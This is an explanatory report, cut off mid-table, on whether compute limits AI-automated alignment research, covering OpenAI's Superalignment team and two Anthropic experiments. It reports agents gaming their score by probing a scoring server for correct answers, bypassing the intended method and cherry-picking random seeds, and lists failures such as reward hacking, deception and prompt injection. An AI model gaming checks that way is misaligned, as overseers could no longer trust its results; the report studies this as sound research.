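# Inference compute as the limit on alignment research done by AI systems

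## Alignment research, inference compute and what it means for an input to bind

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A model has an alignment failure if it flatters its users, lies to them, or gives weapons advice when someone rewords the request cleverly enough. Alignment researchers look for such failures, try to explain them and try to train them out. Some also study how people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. Capability research aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever people use them for. The two fields share most of their methods, and inside an AI company they compete for the same chips. "Safety research" is a broader term that usually covers alignment research along with work on misuse and other dangers.

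People have done most alignment research so far, and few people work on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to get AI systems to do this research. If that works, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a program. The supply of computing power ("compute") might then determine how fast the field advances, as the supply of people has until now.

### The working week

Suppose a researcher wants to stop a model from flattering its users. She first has to choose the problem, which means deciding that flattery matters more than the model's other flaws and defining what counts as flattery. Then she designs an experiment by deciding which training data to change, which model to use and what to compare the result with. To run the experiment, she writes code, launches a training run, fixes a bug and launches it again. Finally, she has to judge the result, because the model might have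 stopped flattering people by becoming rude to everyone, or the fix might fail in conversations unlike the training data. This report calls that last step "checking", which means deciding whether a piece of research is correct and worth building on.

These activities take very unequal amounts of time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers how they worked. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coming up with ideas and planning seemed to be quick, though six of the eight stressed their importance. Coding and debugging took the most time, even for senior people, and one participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single model component. The sample was small and covered AI researchers in general, and the interviews took place before coding agents were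 very capable. The proportions have surely changed since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research cycle of a leading AI company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it, though the staff acknowledge that the ratings are their own guesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a similar slow loop for alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). A researcher proposes a method, runs it, and checks that the fix carries over to new situations without damaging the model's general ability. They think human researcher time still limits this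 work.

Some alignment work fits the loop badly. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, divides the field by what it would take to automate it:

- Empirical alignment research is the design and execution of experiments, once somebody has settled what the experiments are meant to achieve.
- Conceptual alignment research is the theoretical work, heavy on judgement, of settling that: what "aligned" should mean, how to get there and how to measure it.
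- Direct alignment work makes one particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt calls this engineering, where empirical research is science.

He classes the design of tests and metrics as conceptual work. This seems reasonable even though the people who run the experiments often design the tests too, and often find that the hardest part, because one can easily imagine an agent that is very good at raising a score but has no idea whether it is the right score.

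The division matters for any argument about compute because the kinds of work need different inputs. Empirical work needs agents and machines to run their experiments, and it produces a measurement. Conceptual work needs little except thinking, so in principle a lab could do it with inference compute alone. But Cotton-Barratt notes that conceptual work gives no verifiable signal of progress, so a thousand copies of a model may write a great deal of philosophy without getting anywhere. He also thinks conceptual work is the most valuable kind to automate. A lab that automated it well would be approximately done, whereas automated empirical and direct work would mostly keep systems safe enough until the lab reached that point. He adds that developers might be better at training an aligned system than at measuring how aligned it is, in which case optimizing hard for the best available measure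 could leave them with a worse system.

### Training, inference and agents

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips running for months. Running the trained model is called inference. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token requires some computation. A company can spread the cost of training over all its later users, but it pays for inference with each use. Epoch AI agrees but doubts that this expense will remain a burden, because the dollar cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

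An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. This form of the name comes from Anthropic's studies.

Such an agent uses compute in two ways. It uses inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model, when it reads papers, plans and writes code. It uses experiment compute when it trains or tests another model, and a human researcher who ran the same experiment would use just as much. Testing a model is technically inference too, but it counts here as experiment compute. The same chips can often do both kinds of work.

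Labour done by AI researchers can be measured in agent-hours or human-equivalent hours. A copy is one running instance of an AI researcher, and an agent-hour is one copy running for an hour, whether or not it solves the problem. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of successful work a skilled human researcher does in an hour. An agent-hour may produce much more or less than one human-equivalent hour of work, and the ratio can vary widely between tasks.

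Chips differ too, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts each chip by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so a chip with two and a half times the H100's peak counts as 2.5. When Epoch AI opened this tracker, cumulative capacity worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude for inference, where the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory often matters more than its peak arithmetic. AI developers also rent much of the compute they use, so chip ownership doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore describes separate estimates of the compute that developers use in research, training and inference.

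### Why the price of a token is not its cost

Labs publish a price per million tokens for use of their API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests. The lab's own cost for those tokens is mostly private, and it can be much higher or lower than the price. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), Anthropic's margin went from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025. If these are margins on the cost of serving customers, each dollar of sales cost the company $1.94 in 2024 and about 60 cents in 2025. An outsider who used the price as an estimate of the cost would have guessed too low in 2024 and too high in 2025.

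Prices also change for reasons that have little to do with the cost of computation. Epoch AI expects that, if current trends hold, a shortage of compute will raise the price of access to the best models while everyday users shift to smaller, cheaper ones. Over the long run, prices have fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did comparable or better work for ten cents per million.

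When the lab itself is the user, the short-run cost of an hour of AI research depends on what the chips would otherwise be doing, because a lab commits to chips long in advance and cannot enlarge its fleet in a week. Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $800 billion, according to the reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the research costs the lab little more than the electricity. If they would serve paying customers, the lab loses the sale, and the API price is a better estimate of the cost than the power bill.

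### When an input binds

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers, who can each prepare two experiments a week, and machines that can run fifty a week. The laboratory completes twenty experiments a week, and its machines are idle more than half the time. An eleventh researcher would raise the total to twenty-two, but more machines would not raise it at all.

With thirty researchers, the same laboratory prepares sixty experiments a week, but its machines still run only fifty, so the queue grows by ten every week. Hiring more researchers wouldn't raise output, so the laboratory doubles its machines, which can then run a hundred experiments a week. But if the senior staff can judge only fifty-five results a week, output rises from fifty to fifty-five instead of doubling, and unread results pile up.

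With R researchers, machines that can run M experiments a week and senior staff who can judge J results a week, the weekly output in this example is

output = min(2R, M, J)

and only the smallest of the three terms matters. Relieving one limit helps until the next smallest takes over, which may happen almost at once. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected something similar on a larger scale: even with abundant AI labour, the time that experiments take to run would hold progress back.

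Real laboratories are more flexible than this. A researcher waiting for machines can shrink the experiment or think harder about which one to run, and a laboratory with spare machines can try ten variants instead of picking one. More of almost any input helps a little, so a usable definition has to compare how much each one helps. The binding input is the one for which the same extra spending would raise research output most.

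Suppose another $10,000 would yield two more experiments if spent on staff and half an experiment if spent on machines. People are then the binding input, even if every machine is busy. If machine time became five times cheaper, $10,000 of it would yield about two and a half experiments, and machines would be the binding input even though nobody at the laboratory had changed anything. Because the definition is about where the next dollar should go, an input can bind because it has become cheap, which is not how people normally talk about bottlenecks. A laboratory whose researchers are AI agents spends some of its money on chips to run the researchers and some on chips to run their experiments.

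### Where the plan came from

The idea of spending money on compute to produce alignment research is older than any system that could do the research. In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment. Start-ups use the phrase for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike meant an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. He reasoned that people might manage to build such a system even if they could never solve the whole problem unaided. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because good ideas are often easier to recognize than to come up with, and the system could work faster and try many things in parallel.

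Leike also gave an economic reason. Alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation convert compute, and therefore capital, into alignment progress. He acknowledged the main drawback, that a system able to do this is probably very close to one that speeds up capability research even more.

The proposal was still under discussion in 2025, when Joe Carlsmith took it up in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His standard was AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues for trying largely because humans are slow and scarce, though he also lists too little investment in compute and staff among the ways the plan could fail.

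By then, OpenAI had already officially adopted the plan and disbanded the team responsible for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then scale up with vast amounts of compute. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured at that point to the effort.

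The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...*, cites half a dozen people familiar with its work who said it never got close to the 20%. Company leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of these people said that nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the figure, and that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI described the change as folding them into its wider research arm.

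Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike had said publicly that his team was at times "struggling for compute". Two years earlier he had said the field was short of people. The episode is a fair example of the limit moving from people to compute, though the team needed the chips mainly for experiments that humans had designed, since no AI system of the time could have done the research. OpenAI as a whole also had plenty of compute, which its leaders chose to use elsewhere.

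Many of the people involved continued this work at other companies. Leike now heads alignment at Anthropic, according to the wiki entry *Jan Leike*. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the researchers who left OpenAI that summer, co-authored the Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope such systems will find new ways to align AI, while many safety experts fear them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls automated alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence. But it argues that this research could produce convincing, badly wrong safety assessments even if the AI agents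 doing it sabotage nothing.

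## The argument that automation turns a labour shortage into a compute shortage

The argument has five premises:

1. The hours that skilled researchers can work now limit progress in alignment.
2. AI agents can supply research hours of adequate quality.
3. Inference compute determines how many copies of those agents a lab can run.
4. No other input runs short before inference compute does.
5. Inference compute is scarce, because paying customers and capability research need it too.

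If all five hold, a lab that automates alignment research becomes short of chips instead of people. Leike's 2022 proposal contained roughly the first three. The other two matter just as much, because a lab with spare chips could run more copies of its agents, and a lab that couldn't check or test its agents' ideas would gain nothing by running more.

### Hours and their quality

Chen and colleagues hold that researcher hours are the limit even for alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure. These failures make the best case for the premise that labour is the limit. The tests exist, the models in their study are small, and training one takes about half an hour on a single chip, so getting from an idea to a result mostly requires a researcher's time.

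Elsewhere, the field may not be short of research hours. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from early 2026, Leike writes that Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable models concentrated on "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to verify, for much of 2025. The research made little progress, and he doesn't really know why. Ten times as many researchers might have found the problem sooner, or just made ten times as many failed attempts. Carlsmith mentions the bleaker possibility that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team was already short of chips when people still did all the research. The premise of a labour shortage is most plausible for empirical work on failures that researchers already know how to measure.

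Leike is also the most prominent believer in the agents' quality. By the time of that post, Claude wrote almost all of the research code, ran standard workflows mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. It lacked "taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, but Leike says such decisions take up only a very small part of his team's time. He suggests making up for poor taste by letting the models try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an experiment in which agents beat a human baseline, likewise suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for poor taste.

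The time a research task takes is a poor measure of its importance, though. A researcher who picks the wrong problem in an afternoon can waste the following three months. Good brainstorming also doesn't guarantee good research. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model to pass the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview, but the same post lists it among the models that worried Leike, because it "loves hacking test cases".

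Bowkis and colleagues raise the main objection to the premise. They criticise a plan in which agents help to build a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. People hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task. An hour of such research could do more harm than good, because if the agents do the fuzzy parts badly and nobody notices, their errors enter the case for trusting the next generation, which then does more of the work.

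Some people reject the argument's premise. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a camp that expects AI labour to remain unhelpful or unsafe until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment. He quotes Leahy and colleagues, who say the plan has "an ordering error" because a lab needs aligned AI before it can safely use AI to do alignment. Carlsmith also reports that, as of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought humans would need to enhance their own intelligence before attempting the alignment problem.

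### Copies and chips

OpenAI's Superalignment plan relied on the premise that compute determines how many copies of an AI researcher can work at once. This premise follows mostly from how models are stored and run. A trained model is a file that takes almost no effort to duplicate, but every running copy occupies chips. A lab that wants another thousand copies needs enough chips to run them, but it doesn't have to recruit anyone or wait for students to graduate.

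A thousand copies of a model may not be worth a thousand researchers, however, because more chips add copies without adding independent opinions. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The commenter adds that judgement calls run through the work, from how to structure the code to which patterns to flag, so a lab can't check them separately.

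The hardest premise to defend is that nothing else runs short before inference compute. The usual defence is Leike's point, repeated on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, that good ideas are easier to recognize than to come up with. If so, a few good reviewers could keep up with a great many agents. Carlsmith adds that reviewers needn't hold up the work, because they could read it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. But Anthropic thinks evaluation could become the core bottleneck. In that case automation would turn the shortage of researchers into a shortage of reviewers, who are largely the same people. Experiment compute is the other obvious resource that could run short first.

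Carlsmith also worries about data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. He has a further worry about "shlep", the tedious, job-specific effort it takes to get an AI system to do a particular job well. Shortages of data or of this effort would make the agents worse than they could have been, rather than leave them waiting for machines.

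The evidence that inference compute is scarce comes largely from company accounts. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, while an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development includes safety work, so the figure doesn't show how much was spent on capability research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Alignment agents at such a company would compete for chips mainly with other AI researchers.

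Customers are short of compute too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic capped usage at peak hours and that OpenAI then said it would double its limits. Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. The question covered plan allowances as well as capacity caps, and a plan allowance would slow a customer even if there were spare chips. Some of the scarcity is also deliberate, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather temporarily lose some customers than buy too much compute.

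The obvious objection is that the supply of compute is growing very fast. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. That is more than Downing's figure for the whole first half, though the two figures may not cover quite the same costs. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Forlini (2026) is less sure, and warns in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that competition and infrastructure costs could seriously hamper the company.

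Signing contracts for compute also doesn't guarantee its delivery. Patience puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $895 billion after an amendment to the filing. Up to $44.6 billion of that depends on financing that the supplier Nscale has yet to find, and Anthropic may cancel a further $34.9 billion with another supplier, Lambda. Epoch AI expects a compute crunch to most affect work with long contexts, where a model has to process a lot of text at once, and research agents do this kind of work.

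### A simple model

Let h be the number of human researchers and n the number of copies. Let q be the quality of a copy, meaning its weekly output as a fraction of one human researcher's. Research labour, counted in human researchers, is then

L = h + q·n

A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so q reaches 1 when an agent-hour yields about a quarter of a human-equivalent hour.

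The number of copies is

n = s·C / c

where C is the lab's fleet in H100-equivalents, s is the share of the fleet that the lab gives to safety agents, and c is the compute that one copy occupies. To take invented figures, a fleet of 100,000 with a 1% share and 2.5 H100-equivalents per copy runs 400 copies. If q is a quarter, they add as much labour as 100 people.

Combining the two formulas gives L = h + (q/c)·s·C. A lab can therefore get more AI labour by enlarging its fleet (C), using a larger share of it (s) or getting more research from each chip (q/c). A larger model that thinks for longer raises q, but it also raises c, and a lab that doubles both gains no labour. The lab may still prefer the better model, because fewer, better copies leave less work to check.

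*Alignment is not solved* reports that in an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools. In the model's terms, they thought q·n was worth at least a tenth to a quarter of h. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

The formula may overstate what agents contribute, because it adds their work to the researchers' and so treats each copy as a complete replacement for some fraction of a person. If 5% of a researcher's work consists of decisions no agent can make, ten researchers could never do the work of more than 200, however many copies helped them. The formula also assumes that the thousandth copy contributes as much as the first, though the copies may all have the same idea.

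Labour alone produces nothing, so the model also needs the machines' weekly limit M and the reviewers' weekly limit J from the laboratory described earlier. The inputs there were perfect complements, meaning that none could replace another. With L researchers, who still prepare two experiments a week each,

output = min(2L, M, J)

so more inference raises output only while 2L is the smallest of the three.

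If the inputs can partly replace one another, a simple choice is the geometric mean:

output = (2L × M × J)^(1/3)

Here M and J are the lab's machine time and reviewing time, and they no longer act as ceilings. A lab short of reviewers, for instance, can ask them to skim. Adding inference now always helps, but with diminishing returns, since doubling research labour raises output by only 26%.

That doesn't make inference the binding input. With three equally weighted inputs, and a constant price for each, the next dollar should go to whichever input the lab spends least on. A lab that spends more on agents than on reviewers should hire a reviewer before running more agents. The equal weights are arbitrary, though, and how far extra labour can substitute for experiments is disputed.

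### Three laboratories

The table applies both versions to three invented laboratories, and shows what happens to weekly output when each doubles its number of copies.

| Laboratory | 2L | M | J | Output, perfect complements | Output, with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people and 400 weak agents (q = ¼) | 220 | 300 | 300 | 220 → 300 | 271 → 336 |
| 400 excellent agents (q = 2) and one reviewer | 1,600 | 300 | 15 | 15 → 15 | 193 → 243 |
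| 10 people and 10 good agents (q = 1), with ample reviewers | 40 | 300 | 300 | 40 → 60 | 153 → 175 |

The laboratory with weak agents seems to clearly support the argument. Its agents are much worse than its staff but still supply ten times as much labour, and adding more agents would raise output until the machines and reviewers had no spare capacity.

But this depends on why the agents are weak. The table assumes that they are slow but that their results are sound. Suppose instead that they work at human speed and get three results in four wrong. Their q is the same, but 400 copies now prepare 800 experiments a week, and the laboratory can run and judge only 300. If it handles its human researchers' 20 first, it has room for 280 from the agents, of which 70 are sound, for a total of 90 useful results. Doubling the number of copies doesn't change that total. So q alone doesn't determine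 whether more inference helps, because it doesn't distinguish slow agents from careless ones, whose wrong results also take up machines and reviewers' time.

In the laboratory with one reviewer, the reviewer is the binding input whether or not agents can substitute for reviewers. The agents could prepare over a hundred times as many experiments as the reviewer can judge. If agents and reviewers are complements, extra copies of the agent add nothing to output. If agents can substitute for reviewers, 400 more copies raise output by 26%, and so does one more reviewer. At the rates that Chen and colleagues give, about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, the copies would cost about $269,000 a week and the extra reviewer $6,000.

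The substitution figure is also hard to believe here. To check 193 results a week, the reviewer would have to give each one about a thirteenth of the usual attention, which is a poor basis for deciding whether an AI system is safe. Perfect complements seem a more realistic assumption for checking. A real laboratory would move its remaining researchers into reviewing, so people would still be the scarce input after the agents had taken over the research.

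The laboratory with ten copies fits the argument best. If the inputs are complements, ten more copies would raise its output by half, and the only other way to raise it would be to hire. But running ten copies around the clock at $4 an hour each costs about $6,700 a week, not much more than one researcher, so no manager would choose to stop there. Ten copies would take up only 0.025% of the hypothetical fleet of 100,000. A laboratory with so few copies must be unable to get chips at the going price, or its own company must have refused to provide them.

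### Cheap labour and plentiful labour

People often confuse the claim that AI labour is cheap with the claim that it is plentiful. It is cheap if a human-equivalent hour costs less from an agent than from a person, and plentiful if a lab can get a great many such hours.

At Chen and colleagues' rates, an agent is cheaper than a person if it needs fewer than 37.5 agent-hours to do an hour of human work, excluding the cost of experiments, which both need. An agent that needed 50 agent-hours would cost $200 for the same work. A rich enough lab could still run a million such agents, so labour could be plentiful even if it wasn't cheap.

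Labour can also be both cheap and scarce. The $4 price for an hour of an agent's work reflects present demand and doesn't show how many hours anyone could buy at that price. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a quick post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers how demand might grow. The labs' compute roughly triples each year, while Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold. If both trends continued, revenue per unit of compute would more than triple every year, and the owners of chips could raise their prices to match. Patel sees no deep reason why the revenue trend has to continue, and agents may also come to need less compute for the same work. But even if the price rose tenfold, an agent would cost $40 an hour, well under the $150 for a person, and could still be very hard to get.

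The argument for a compute shortage depends on AI labour being cheap but limited in supply. If it isn't cheap, a lab will keep hiring people. If it is both cheap and plentiful, the lab will run more copies until it runs out of machines to test their ideas or reviewers to read the results, and inference compute will no longer be the limit. A forecast of millions of AI researchers working at very low cost is therefore a reason to doubt that inference compute will be what limits research.

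Both views could be true if copies are plentiful in a company as a whole but scarce in its alignment team because s is small. The shortage would then come from the company's own choices, as it did for the Superalignment team.

### Carlsmith's reason for urgency

Carlsmith worries about what happens if AI labour goes only to capability research. In *AI for AI safety* he describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, AI systems help people learn to make AI safe, so people can safely use more capable systems for the same purpose. He calls the level of capability that people know how to make safe the "safety range". The aim is to keep the most capable existing system within that range, by extending the range fast enough or holding capability back.

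Suppose a company has 100 people working on capability and 100 on safety, then gives the capability side 10,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as a person. That side now has the labour of 10,100 researchers, compared with 100 for safety. If research speed roughly tracks labour, AI soon becomes more capable than the company can make safe. Carlsmith calls this "a recipe for disaster", unless making AI safe turns out to need little labour or developers hold capability back for a long time. He doubts that anyone will manage a long pause, so he wants AI labour on the safety side as well. Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own work, saying that automation has to help safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

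Giving safety and capability research equal numbers of copies might not be enough. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argues in a comment that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, because people can measure its success by revenue, or eventually by the world's output of chips and electricity. They have to rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether alignment research is working. They can also recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities and try again. In the model's terms, q would be higher for capability agents. If it were twice as high, the safety side would need twice the compute to get the same labour. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that trouble with evaluation slows capability research too, which gives companies a reason to solve it. But he accepts that alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate, and that mistakes in other fields may do less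 harm.

Urgency also affects how much compute the plan needs. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions against it. He thinks it might be short, or might never come. He notes that using it would take large amounts of compute, but takes no position on how much. Suppose the work requires 10,000 researcher-years. Over ten years, 1,000 people could do it. Over three months it would take 40,000, and nobody could recruit and train that many alignment researchers in time, so nearly all of them would have to be copies of AI systems. This calculation assumes that the work divides into 40,000 parts that can proceed at once. If each result depends on the one before, extra copies can't make up for the shorter time.

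## Two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Anthropic has run two experiments that test fairly directly whether a lab can use compute to get alignment results. In each, copies of Claude worked in parallel for days on an alignment problem, without a person choosing their next steps. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported the first in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the second in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August.

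### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves will sometimes teach it the wrong thing. Researchers can study this problem now through weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) takes the place of the people and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. A stronger model (the student) then trains on those labels. The outcome can range from a student that only reproduces the teacher's mistakes to one that learns the intended task and outperforms the teacher.

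Wen and colleagues measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

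The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion, small enough to keep each training run under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97.

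Each copy had a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write code and train models. The copies posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

The human baseline is weaker than it looks. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they also put in a total of only 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues pay human researchers, that time would cost $16,800, excluding any training runs. The agents cost about $18,000, so they got a far better result for roughly the same money.

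That $18,000 is about $22 per agent-hour. Wen and colleagues describe the total as the cost of "compute and API calls", and Anthropic describes it as "tokens and model training expenses". It therefore includes both the inference compute used to run Claude and the experiment compute used to train the small models, and neither source gives separate figures for them. It excludes the wages of the people who built the tasks.

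One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A stranger method favoured examples whose labels fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts internally, and reached 0.75. The agents also succeeded in many research directions that the authors had expected to fail. The authors could still follow the methods, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have taken. This supports Leike's claim that good ideas are easier to recognize than to invent, at least when a machine has already scored them.

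### Nine copies with the same idea

The PGR of 0.97 came from a team of copies that each started with a different hint. The researchers kept the hints vague on purpose, suggesting, for example, that one copy use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and that another reweight the training data. They also ran nine copies without any hints. According to Anthropic, that team made much less progress, though it still reached almost triple the human baseline, which means a PGR a little under 0.7.

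Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. They measured how widely each team spread its work across these families using Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone works on the same family and rises as the work spreads out. The undirected team's entropy soon fell sharply as its members converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

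Copies of one model evidently tend to have the same ideas as well as make the same mistakes. If nine copies pursue three ideas, the lab pays for nine researchers but explores about as widely as it would with three.

Vague hints prevented the collapse, but more detailed guidance made results worse. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that had to start from them wasted compute. Requiring a fixed workflow, from proposal to plan to full training run, also made results worse. Agents without one would first test an idea's premise with a quick experiment that used little compute. The evidence about the idea pool and the fixed workflow is weaker, because it comes from development runs that the researchers never repeated at full scale.

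Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says the only meaningful human role in this research was proposing research directions. This understates the human contribution, because people also found a problem that had a usable score, built the tests and caught the agents cheating on them.

### How the agents gamed the score

None of the authors predicted how the agents would cheat. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was right, agents ran the programs against tests instead.

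Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would submit its predictions, change one and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Others trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting numbers, kept the one that happened to perform best and used it to train the next generation.

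Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents just budgeted their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The researchers also confined the search to the chat task because the agents had found so many ways to cheat on the other two.

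Some of the gain behind the 0.97 figure is probably luck or overfitting to one dataset. The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, so they were choosing between methods by their results on the test data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the gains did not reach production

The authors therefore tried two of the methods on the maths and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

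The last test applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure on which Anthropic trains its products. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested on that infrastructure.

The method they tried works out which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, partly by comparing them with the student's own preferences. On Anthropic's production data, the base model barely preferred one reply to the other, so the method had little to correct the labels with. The authors suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they asked the model for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. They may be right, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features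 of the data and models they were discovered on. Labs do research on small models in the hope that the results will carry over to large ones, but the very good result that the $18,000 paid for was limited to two small models.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave their agents the more practical task of fixing a known flaw in a model without making the model worse in other ways. They assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten flaws, for up to 48 hours.

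Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each of the five copies then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected any that used benchmark data, or training data from Claude or any larger model. If the code passed, it trained a small open model with two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. A separate program scored the trained model, and the copy posted the result for the others to read before starting again.

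A method is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the model improves from 40% to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap and scores 50%. Three to five benchmarks measured each flaw, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores. Scores of 80% and 20% on two benchmarks give a mean of 40%, and if the model fails to improve on just one benchmark, the mean is zero.

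The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed for each flaw.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that contradicts its own belief | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
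| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in adversarial wrapping | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
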